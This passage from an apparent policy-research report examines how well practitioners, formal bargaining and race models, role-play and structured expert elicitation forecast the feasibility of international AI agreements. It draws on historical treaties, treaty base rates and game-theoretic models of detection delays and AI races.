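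### Two failures and what people expected of them

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control over the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* attributes the plan's failure to the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. According to one of the works it reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

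Influential people took the idea seriously between 1944 and 1951, when the shock of the bomb made respectable some proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. Their interest alone doesn't make the plan a false hope, because people can take a proposal seriously without expecting it to succeed. Governments also make some proposals in order to look reasonable when the other side refuses, and some people suspected that the zero option was one of these. The case clearly belongs in the right-hand column, but its row depends on which officials we consider.

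The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed differently. Governments adopted it easily, but not all of them complied. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the treaty has no formal process for inspections, and that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. In 1980 the U.S. government publicly asked Moscow whether an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk pointed to a breach, so the R Street Institute's claim that the countries obeying the treaty "never saw the defection coming" is too strong. Still, the suspicion arose years after the treaty was signed, and proof took another decade.

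A forecast that Moscow would sign the convention was therefore right, but a forecast that it would comply was wrong. Practitioners' experience of the later talks on verification may be more useful. Washington rejected a verification plan partly because inspectors might see companies' proprietary information. A veteran of those talks could reasonably expect American AI companies to object to inspections of their data centres for the same reason.

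Wide agreement when a treaty is signed may be weak evidence that it will last. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties with overwhelming support have often proved fragile, while those that emerged from intense dispute have often been sturdy. One possible reason is selection, since a contested treaty has to be fairly robust to be adopted. Even so, treaty designers shouldn't take enthusiasm for vague AI principles as evidence that governments would keep to a stricter agreement.

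### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of success. According to *Lessons for COP30*, it phased out 98 percent of the substances that deplete the ozone layer. Producers could develop substitutes for most uses, and the protocol encouraged countries to join by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. The U.S. government had pushed for controls, so some of its officials evidently thought an agreement worth trying. But the protocol's success is evidence about practitioners' judgement only if we compare it with what they predicted before September 1987. Without those predictions, it shows only that an effective global treaty is possible, which few sceptics of AI treaties deny.

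Pessimists were right that the United States would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate agreement that bound the United States without also committing developing countries. The protocol set emissions limits for the United States but not for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

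This supports relying on practitioners for claims about American procedure, where their experience is most relevant. But the vote was public, so an attentive outsider could also have correctly forecast that the Senate would refuse. The Kyoto Protocol still came into force in 2005 without the United States, so a forecast that it would never take effect would have been wrong.

The cases can now go into the four cells, though not all of them fit neatly.

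| Claim | What happened | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow will refuse the zero option | It refused for four years, then signed in 1987 | Correct for 1983, wrong for 1988 |
| Moscow will refuse a test ban with adequate inspections | It signed a narrower ban without them | Correct rejection |
| Governments will put nuclear technology under international control | Moscow refused | False hope, for those who expected it |
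| Countries will keep a biological weapons ban without inspections | The Soviet Union cheated | False hope |
| The Senate will not approve Kyoto | The president never asked it to | Correct rejection |
| The ozone treaty will work | It largely did | Correct hope, if officials predicted it |

Six famous cases can't show how often such judgements prove right, and the verdict on several of them depends on the deadline and wording chosen. The only rejection counted as wrong here is wrong because of its date.

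### How often treaties work

Base rates can correct for memorable cases if they count the right thing. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review they did with others. The review gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of 82 of the better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had no measurable effect overall.

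Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. Oversight and transparency didn't seem to help. This counts against AI proposals that rely on monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring is useless. Governments may choose closer oversight for problems where they expect cheating, which would make treaties with oversight look less effective.

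Two limits matter even more for AI. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the INF Treaty and would leave out a U.S.–China agreement. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that a treaty with no measurable effect may have failed, or may have had an effect that nobody studied well enough to detect. *Lessons for COP30* is less cautious and describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties in the world, not the number evaluated.

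Political scientist Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2020) examines what governments write into agreements, using a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. Just over half provide for monitoring. Sixty-three percent of disarmament agreements formally involve an international organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Seventy percent of the sample have withdrawal clauses, and 19 percent have escape clauses, which let a member suspend some obligations without leaving.

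A practitioner who says that governments never accept outside monitoring of their weapons is wrong, at least about the agreements they sign. But a sample of concluded agreements can't show how many monitoring proposals failed. An exit clause doesn't make an agreement weak, since governments may accept stricter terms when they know they can leave. Finke's four months' notice for an AI agreement fits a common practice.

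A study of arms control alone is less encouraging. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 during a two-day research event. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight, a larger share than in any of the other three categories (consultation, self-reporting by members, and independent verification). This is hard to reconcile with Koremenos's 63 percent, but the samples cover different periods and agreements.

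Tefera and colleagues also found that the number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. A forecaster would expect 17 in the next decade based on the 1990s, but only one based on the years from 2000 to 2019. Both figures cover every kind of weapon and every group of countries, so the rate for AI agreements between the United States and China must be far lower. Practitioners' expectation that there will be no verified AI treaty soon is consistent with the recent base rate, but they would need to know more to rule out a treaty on particular terms.

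### From nuclear weapons to AI

Most of these cases concern nuclear weapons, so their value for AI depends partly on an analogy that researchers dispute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that use it, and some of their lessons do not depend on how the technology works. One is that a rival will consider a plan unfair if it preserves the other side's lead, which was a common explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure and is an objection to Plan A. Another is that a shock can briefly make ambitious proposals respectable, although most still fail.

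Verification depends more on the technology. Some researchers compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium that inspectors track, because both are physical and few suppliers can make them. One of the reviewed works argues that this could make an AI treaty about as hard to verify as a nuclear one. But chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a country could copy a finished AI model, which it could not do with a bomb.

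Critics add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than treaties do. They also point out that no event has united opinion about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The review argues that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and bold ideas, and because people can learn from seeing which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

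That is a good defence for someone looking for ideas, but it doesn't justify assuming that officials will forecast AI agreements as accurately as analysts forecast nuclear programmes in the 1960s. Those analysts produced seven estimates in ten years on more than 30 countries, about weapons that take years to build. People forecasting frontier AI agreements care mostly about two countries, and the technology can change between one estimate and the next. In Miller's study, 13 of the 15 testable judgements about China were right, but they concerned a weapon that Beijing might want, so they don't show how well analysts could predict which limits it would accept.

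The R Street Institute's second example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which five powers limited their battleships until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without those limits. The institute blames this failure, like that of the biological weapons ban, on the difficulty of verification and how little countries lost by defecting. But Japan left openly, so better inspections would not have kept it in. For AI, the biological weapons ban is evidence for inspections, while the naval treaty is better evidence for long notice periods and a plan in case a member leaves.

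Tefera and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from cluster munitions. Frustrated by vetoes in the usual forum, a group of governments set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included civil society groups, and 111 countries signed the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. A practitioner who predicted either a treaty or the major military powers' absence from it was right. The approach may suit norms on autonomous weapons, but it would do much less for frontier AI because the two leading developer countries are among those most likely to stay out.

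### What a scored archive would need

*How Good Is Your Batting Average* (2016) describes how Sherman Kent and Abbot Smith, who ran the office that produced U.S. national intelligence estimates, led a check of judgements in more than 200 of them between 1955 and 1962. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith reports that he tried to count the right and wrong judgements to get an overall score but found it impossible. Miller later managed such a count by limiting it to nuclear weapons and leaving out judgements too vague to check.

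An archive for treaties could do the same. Its compilers should first list proposals, including those that were abandoned early, and then look for forecasts about them. Starting from the forecasts that people still quote would fill the archive with famous mistakes. The sources should be documents from the time, such as the declassified estimates that the National Security Archive (2005) has collected. Each entry would need the exact terms, a deadline and any conditions, as in this one for the test ban.

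| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Joint Chiefs of Staff, writing to the secretary of defense |
| Claim | The Soviet Union will not accept a test ban with essential verification and inspection |
| Probability | None given; "apparent" suggests near certainty |
| Deadline and conditions | None given |
| Did governments adopt that agreement? | No |
| Did they adopt another on the same subject? | Yes, in 1963, without inspections |

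Asking separately whether an agreement was adopted and whether countries complied with it would keep the biological weapons ban from counting as a simple success. The people who code the forecasts should not know the results, or should at least work apart from those who code the results. Koremenos (2009), a working paper on the treaty sample, describes a similar separation, in which one team recorded the problem that each agreement was meant to solve and a completely different team answered more than 500 questions about its design. Statements that repeat one another, such as those of ten officials citing the same estimate, should count as little more than one statement.

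The archive would also need many cases, since someone who made a single wrong forecast may only have been unlucky, as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* explains. Long-range forecasts are scarcer, but some exist. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) used an old Tetlock dataset to score predictions about national borders and nuclear status, which were chosen because they change slowly enough to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

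Suppose an archive held five agreements that came about, and professionals had called one of them infeasible. The share of feasible agreements that professionals reject could then be anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. Suppose also that they reject 95 percent of infeasible agreements, and that a designer gives a new proposal a 30 percent chance of being feasible. If professionals reject the proposal, the designer's estimate could fall to less than 1 percent or only to 24 percent, depending on where in that range the share lies.

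If professionals had wrongly rejected 12 of 40 agreements, the share would lie between about 17 and 47 percent, and the designer's estimate between 7 and 17. Even that archive would miss feasible agreements that officials never proposed, so it would probably understate how often professionals reject agreements that could have worked.

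## Whether formal models do better

Nobody has compiled the records needed to measure how often practitioners reject workable agreements, so a designer might prefer to trust a formal model, which calculates a prediction from written assumptions. Researchers have tested such models against experts and simpler methods a few times. The model with the best record against experts used data from those same experts. In the largest test of rival models, a simple average of what the parties wanted was as accurate as the best model. Acting out a conflict predicted its outcome better than either experts or game theorists did, but researchers tested this on only a handful of conflicts.

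### The CIA's bargaining model

The best-known comparison took place inside the CIA, which tried a model built by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. To use it, analysts choose an issue, place the possible outcomes on a scale and list everyone with a stake. They then estimate each player's position, how much the player cares about the issue (its salience), and how much influence the player could use.

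The model then analyzes the players in pairs. If A challenges B, the chance that B resists equals B's salience. If B resists, A's chance of winning depends on the power of each side and its supporters. Suppose B's salience is 0.6 and A would win half the time if B resisted. A would then get its way with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. A challenges B if it expects to do better that way than by leaving B alone.

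Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, published an assessment of the model in 1995. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) reports that Feder found the model and the analysts each pointed in the right direction about 90 percent of the time. He also found that the model got the outcome exactly right about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and that when the two disagreed, the model was right. *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile, quotes Feder as saying that the forecasts came before the events, so nobody could have adjusted the model to fit known results.

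The analysts matched the model's 90 percent figure, so it doesn't favour the model. The 60 percent figure depends on what counts as exactly right, and Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most published assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured. An analyst who writes that two factions will compromise may be correct without giving a point on the scale, but the model always outputs one. It also matters that this account of the comparison comes from the model's author.

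The analysts were the model's only source of data, so the result doesn't show that anyone could do without them. It suggests that people can know what each faction wants and how hard it will fight, and still combine those facts badly. A former official might be a good source on what the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the AI companies each want from an AI agreement, but a poor judge of what they would all accept.

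### Forecasting European laws

In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues held a larger contest between rival models, testing them on 162 disputed issues in 66 proposed EU laws. Experts told them what each member state, the European Commission and the European Parliament wanted on each issue, and how much each cared. Some models followed the formal voting rules step by step, while others treated the decision as a bargain.

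The most accurate was the compromise model, which is just a weighted average:

Predicted outcome = Σ (position × power × salience) / Σ (power × salience)

Here is how it would handle an invented dispute over data centre inspections, on a scale from 0 (no inspections) to 100 (inspections anywhere at any time).

| Invented player | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. security agencies | 80 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
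| U.S. AI companies | 20 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chinese leadership | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

The prediction is 40, and a plain average of the three positions is 37. If another expert thought the Chinese leadership cared as much as the others, the prediction would fall to 33.

*Power in the European Union* (Golub 2020) reports that even the compromise model typically missed by 17 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, and that the plain average did just as well. In *Evidence with insight*, the closing chapter of the 2006 book, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén report that the models based on voting rules did worst and that Bueno de Mesquita's model did only a little better. His model had matched the compromise model in an earlier, smaller test, but they attribute that result to luck.

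Problems with the data may be part of the reason. Eighteen informants rated the power of each EU institution, and their scores for the Parliament ranged from 44 to 100 under one legislative procedure and from 0 to 75 under another. Schneider and colleagues also say that the experts had trouble recognising some of the concepts the models required. With inputs this uncertain, a model may lose little accuracy by leaving out power and salience.

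Bueno de Mesquita objects that the EU was the wrong place to test a model of threats. Its members deal with each other constantly and try to reach unanimous decisions even when the rules don't require them, which favors forecasts based on an average. He has since built a more complex model with a fourth input, resolve, which is how strongly a player prefers holding firm to reaching a deal. He had expert estimates of resolve for only nine EU issues. The table gives the errors on those nine, in points.

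| Method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Average weighted by influence and salience | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Old model | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| New model with everyone's resolve set to 50 | 10.1 or 16.0 | about 22 |

(The two medians in the last row come from different assumptions about influence.)

With the experts' estimates of resolve, the new model was clearly the most accurate. Without them, its average error was nearly twice that of the weighted average, so much of its advantage came from this one extra input from the experts. The test covered only nine issues, and Bueno de Mesquita was testing his own model. On 37 other issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on and real bargaining was therefore more likely, the new model beat the old one even without data on resolve.

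The European tests covered only proposals on which the EU reached a decision, so they didn't test whether the models could predict if there would be an agreement at all. In the invented dispute above, the average is 40 even if Beijing would rather walk out than accept any inspections. The designer of an AI treaty usually needs to know the chance of a walkout before anything else.

### Acting out the conflict

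In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting what people in a dispute will decide. Green gave the same descriptions of six real conflicts to game theorists, to people with no special knowledge who used their own judgement, and to groups, mostly of students, who acted out the parties' roles until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, including some from earlier studies by J. Scott Armstrong.

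| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Manufacturer's plan for a new sales channel | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy on Panalba, one of its drugs | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
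| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen only once in 64 tries.

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from the drug company case. Without it, they would average 28 percent, the same as chance, while role-play would average 61. In that case, the company's board was deciding what to do about a drug, and the drug's users were not represented, which is closer to a calculation of self-interest than to a negotiation. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on the study, argues that the study's design favoured game theory and that the gain over unaided judgement may not be real.

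The game theorists probably did not use much game theory. Green emailed 558 people, and the 21 who sent forecasts spent an average of just under 40 minutes on each conflict. Five students who had taken courses in game theory rated how far the 21 had applied it, based on their explanations, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green had set out to test what game theorists do when given a practical problem, so a low score for the accuracy of their forecasts is weak evidence against a carefully built model.

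Green then added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists preferred. In Green (2004), *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, game theorists were right 31 percent of the time across eight conflicts, students using their own judgement 32 percent, and role-players 62 percent. *The Ombudsman* compares 106 forecasts by experts using unaided judgement with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, and the more experienced experts did no better than the rest.

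Experts' forecasts did improve when they had to reason from past cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each was, and match each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the present conflict. An administrator worked out the forecast from these answers. This method raised accuracy from 32 to 46 percent. Accuracy was 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

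That last figure is the most favorable result for practitioners in any of these tests. Former arms control negotiators have the kind of experience that seemed to help, though people with that experience may also differ from other experts in other ways. The result is also some reason to ask practitioners for several past cases and their outcomes before asking for an opinion.

Imagining the other side's position is a poor substitute for role-play. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* reports that novices who thought through each party's role without acting it out were right 33 percent of the time and experts 31 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing.

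All these percentages are based on very few events. Green's first study had 158 role-play forecasts but only six conflicts, none between two governments, and people forecasting the same conflict from the same description tend to make the same mistakes. Whoever writes the description of a past conflict may also know how it ended and give hints unintentionally. Two researchers, Green and Armstrong, produced most of this evidence, so it should count for somewhat less than independent findings would, as should the opinions of twenty colleagues who share a briefing. Role-play is still promising for AI diplomacy, where researchers already run tabletop exercises, but an hour in a lecture theatre is very different from a negotiation that may take years.

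### When racing pays

None of these tests included a model of an AI race, and nobody can yet score such a model against events. These models are still useful for working out what a person's beliefs imply.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets a benefit A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

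A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains an advantage worth

g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and pays c. If g is larger than c, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is stable but so is a race.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that g is 20.

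| Payoff to one country | If c is 15 | If c is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 65 | 55 |
| Both accelerate | 45 | 35 |
| It holds back alone | 25 | 15 |

When the cost of catastrophe, c, is 15, accelerating is always better. When c is 25, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Holding back is then better only if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than g/c, which is 20/25, or 80 percent. If c were 100, the threshold would be 20 percent.

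The model is a good way to catch inconsistent beliefs. Take an official who thinks the catastrophe would be twice as bad as the advantage is good, gives Beijing a 70 percent chance of holding back, and recommends racing. With c at twice g, the official should hold back if that chance is above 50 percent. So the official has to change one of the three views or explain what the model gets wrong. Either way, a designer learns more than from hearing that the official opposes a pause.

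The model also supports a common argument in Washington, that if China is going to race anyway, the United States should too. But that support depends on Abraham and colleagues' assumption that catastrophe does the same harm, c, whether one country accelerates or both do. In the model, a country whose rival is already racing therefore adds no danger by joining in. If a second racer added further harm greater than g, holding back alone would be the better choice. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, yet they also call the model neutral and objective. That is true of the algebra, but the policy conclusion depends on whether the reader accepts the assumption.

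In a second version, the two countries choose again each round, the technology may arrive in any round, and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose that each country keeps to one pace until the technology arrives, and that g is 20 and c is 15 as before. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, restraint is stable only if it returns at least 0.56 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must return at least 5 more, nine times as much. The prospects for restraint therefore depend heavily on how close the technology is, which most forecasters have recently judged badly.

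Both countries in RAND's model have the same information. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager dropped that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, each side can give up some safety to go faster, and it has less reason to take risks if it learns that the two are far apart, but more if it learns that they are close. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, more information makes a race more dangerous. Formal models can therefore reach different conclusions about whether openness makes a race safer, just as practitioners can, but it is easier to find the assumption behind the difference in the models.

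### Monitoring that reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals that both build weapons often end up poorer, with about the same military balance as before, so they should want to agree on fewer. But monitoring has to reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored side. Inspectors who can count a country's missiles may also learn where they are, which would help an enemy destroy them. If any monitoring strong enough to catch cheating would also expose too much, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

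They apply this to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Such cases are hard to judge because a government planning to cheat would also complain that inspections endanger its security, so we can't tell its motive from a refusal alone.

Suppose inspectors need to see 60 percent of a data centre's activity to be confident of catching a forbidden training run, but Beijing believes that showing more than 40 percent would let Americans copy or sabotage its models. No inspection agreement is then possible, and a practitioner who says that Beijing will refuse is right. But if engineers found a way to catch cheating from 30 percent of the activity, the same practitioner could be wrong within a year, even if Beijing still wanted the same things. It would therefore help designers of an AI agreement to ask practitioners exactly what Beijing fears inspectors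 would see.

### How quickly someone has to notice

Monitoring also has to be fast enough. RAND's report notes that punishment works only if a country can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating. A standard repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how long detection can take before the agreement breaks down.

In each period, a country gets a payoff of 4 if both sides show restraint, 5 if it cheats while the other complies, and 2 if both race. It values a payoff at d times the same payoff one period earlier, where d is between 0 and 1. If it cheats, the other side notices after k periods, and both then race forever.

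Complying forever is worth 4/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 per period for k periods and 2 per period after that, or (5 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d) in total. Restraint holds if complying is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

dᵏ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3

If d is 0.8, d⁴ is 0.41 and d⁵ is 0.33, just under a third, so the agreement holds with a delay of four periods but fails with five.

| Weight on the next period, d | Longest delay the agreement survives |
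|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

The weight d reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement will still matter next period. If there is a 20 percent chance each period that one side builds something that ends the contest, d can't be above 0.8. Faster AI progress therefore shortens the delay an agreement can survive. Similarly, in Gan's model, growing computing power raised the amount of monitoring a pause needed.

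The longest delay also depends on the payoffs. With d at 0.8, it drops from four periods to three if cheating is worth 6 instead of 5, and rises from four to seven if leaders think a race would be worth 0 instead of 2. The formula leaves out what a country suffers while the other cheats, although that may decide whether the country signs.

By the same arithmetic, if the chance of catching a cheat is the same in every period and d is 0.8, a 12.5 percent chance per period is enough to deter cheating, even though the average wait for detection is eight periods. Random inspections can deter despite this long wait because the cheat may lose everything after the first period, whereas a known five-period delay guarantees five periods of gains. A designer could use this to argue for surprise inspections even if each one is unlikely to find anything.

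### Who supplies the numbers

Modellers still need estimates of how long it would take to notice a secret training run, how much Beijing values a lead, and how long either government would stick to a policy. Few people outside government can estimate these things, so modellers tend to ask practitioners or borrow figures from others who have asked them.

Input errors affect different models differently. In the invented dispute over inspections, if everyone places the Chinese leadership at 10 when its real position is 30, the model predicts 40 instead of 47. The 20-point error shrinks to 7 because the prediction also depends on the other players' positions. The detection model is more sensitive to errors. If an expert says four periods when the true number is five, an agreement that would fail appears to hold.

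Modellers may also be closer to the practitioners than they appear. RAND is a think tank that writes for policymakers. Its centre that produced the race model lists Open Philanthropy, which also supported CSET, among its donors. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings, and nothing in the algebra suggests otherwise. But a designer who finds the same view of China in a RAND model and in a former CSET analyst's advice shouldn't assume that the two sources are independent.

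Designers should ask practitioners for the inputs they are best placed to know, such as who can block an agreement and how much they care, and combine them using a simple rule. They can then vary each input over the range that practitioners disagree about. The disagreement matters only if it changes the answer, and the inputs that change it are the ones that most need checking.

### A contest that could settle it

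A useful test would apply every method to the same questions about AI diplomacy before anyone knew the answers. The questions might include whether Washington and Beijing will publish a text on the "joint guardrails" by the end of 2027, and how strict any inspections in it would be, on a scale defined beforehand. The methods should include practitioners' own judgement, a bargaining model with practitioners' inputs, the same model with inputs from well-read outsiders, a plain average of positions, structured analogies, role-play, and a forecast of no change. Each would have to give a probability of no agreement. Nobody who invented one of the methods should run the test.

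A test of whether formal models do better would need far more cases than the earlier tests of role-play. Each method needs about 40 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing one that is right 60 percent of the time from one that is right 30 percent of the time. Distinguishing 40 percent from 30 percent takes about 350 questions per method. U.S.–China talks on AI won't produce that many, so the organisers would have to add negotiations on trade, export controls and other weapons.

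If the bargaining model beat the practitioners who supplied its inputs, as it reportedly did at the CIA, designers should keep asking practitioners about the players but stop asking them to predict the outcome. If outsiders' inputs worked as well, government experience would add little to these forecasts. If the plain average did as well as the model, designers could skip estimating power and salience.

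Race models need a different test, because they predict which conditions favour restraint, not when an agreement will happen. The detection formula implies that, other things being equal, agreements should break down more often when cheating takes longer to discover. Researchers could check this against a large sample of past agreements by recording how long each violation went unnoticed and, for the agreements that held, how quickly inspectors could have found one. If speed of detection made no difference, designers would have little reason to use the formula to set how often inspectors visit a data centre.

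## Whether structured elicitation repairs informal consensus

Bargaining models and race models both need estimates from practitioners, so a more accurate way to collect them would help modellers as well as treaty designers. Structured elicitation collects expert judgements by a fixed procedure, usually with private estimates, recorded reasons and a stated rule for combining the estimates. In tests it has often outperformed ordinary meetings and plain averages, though mostly on questions whose answers could soon be checked. It can't supply information that nobody on the panel has, and missing information may be the bigger problem in forecasting what Washington or Beijing would accept.

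### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to gather the knowledge that people share in a meeting without the pressure to agree with its loudest or most senior member. A facilitator sends every panellist the same questionnaire, and each answers in private. The facilitator then sends back a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons but without names. Panellists answer again, and after two or three rounds the average of their final answers becomes the group's forecast. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend using five to 20 panellists with different kinds of knowledge and weighting their answers equally.

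By their count, Delphi groups did better than plain averages of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Delphi groups also did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one. The comparison with averages is less impressive than it looks, because only five of the 12 studies found a significant improvement from round to round, and two of those five may report the same data. In another, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen, which is what treaty designers mostly want to know.

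Many of the panellists in these studies were students answering factual questions. When one team compared computing staff with naval personnel, each group's accuracy rose over the rounds on questions in its own field and fell on questions outside it, which supports using practitioners. But another study found no gain from Delphi when all the panellists had the same information, and Rowe and Wright point out that these panellists had nothing to learn from each other. Former officials who all rely on the same briefings would be in a similar position.

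The feedback the facilitator gives also matters. In an experiment of their own, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's average, some the other panellists' reasons and some nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their answers less than the others did, but only their changes tended to move towards the truth. A facilitator who tells former officials only that the panel's average is 10 percent may therefore make their answers more alike without making them much more accurate. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that opinions usually converge markedly over the rounds, so a narrow range at the end is weak evidence that the panel has found the right answer.

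RAND also published the best-known attack on its own method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and argued for replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Most of the studies that Rowe and Wright count came later and suggest that this verdict was too harsh. However, their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. A designer who can't arrange a full Delphi may lose little by using a simpler method, provided that people still answer privately and give reasons.

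### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a form of Delphi in which the panellists talk to each other between two private estimates. Each person first studies the question alone and gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asking for a range helps reduce overconfidence. The facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the group discusses why they differ. Finally, each person privately revises their numbers, without having to agree with the others, and the facilitator combines them.

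*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the protocol to AI. Experts receive the complete risk model, estimate each of its parameters at several levels of AI capability, and write down a reason for every estimate. Their discussion focuses on the parameters they disagree about, and medians limit the influence of outliers. Practitioners could do the same for Plan A, for example by estimating the chance that each government takes each step.

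The evidence for IDEA comes largely from its developers. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, they report using it in conservation, biosecurity and intelligence analysis, and say that it has helped people predict accurately which research findings would hold up in repeat studies. That is encouraging, but people forecasting AI treaties don't have many similar cases to draw on, as people forecasting replications do. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) attributes the low uptake of structured methods in natural resource management to a shortage of worked examples.

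Researchers disagree about the last step, which is combining the answers. The protocol recommends averaging everyone's lower bounds, best estimates and upper bounds separately, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes the evidence for this as mixed. Suppose one former official thinks Beijing would open between 5 and 10 data centres to inspectors, and another thinks between 40 and 60. Averaging the bounds gives a range of about 23 to 35, which overlaps neither official's range. The alternative is to turn each person's answers into a probability distribution and average the distributions, so that the result still gives weight to both ranges.

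### Weighting experts by test questions

Delphi and the simplest form of IDEA treat all panellists as equally good. Cooke's classical model, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to those who do well on a test. The analyst asks each expert a set of questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each one, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should expect the truth to fall below the low value 5 percent of the time and above the high value 5 percent of the time. As *Had enough of experts?* (2024) explains, the weight depends on two scores:

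Weight = calibration × information

Calibration measures how well an expert's ranges match the truth. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance alone. Information is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't score well just by giving uselessly wide ones.

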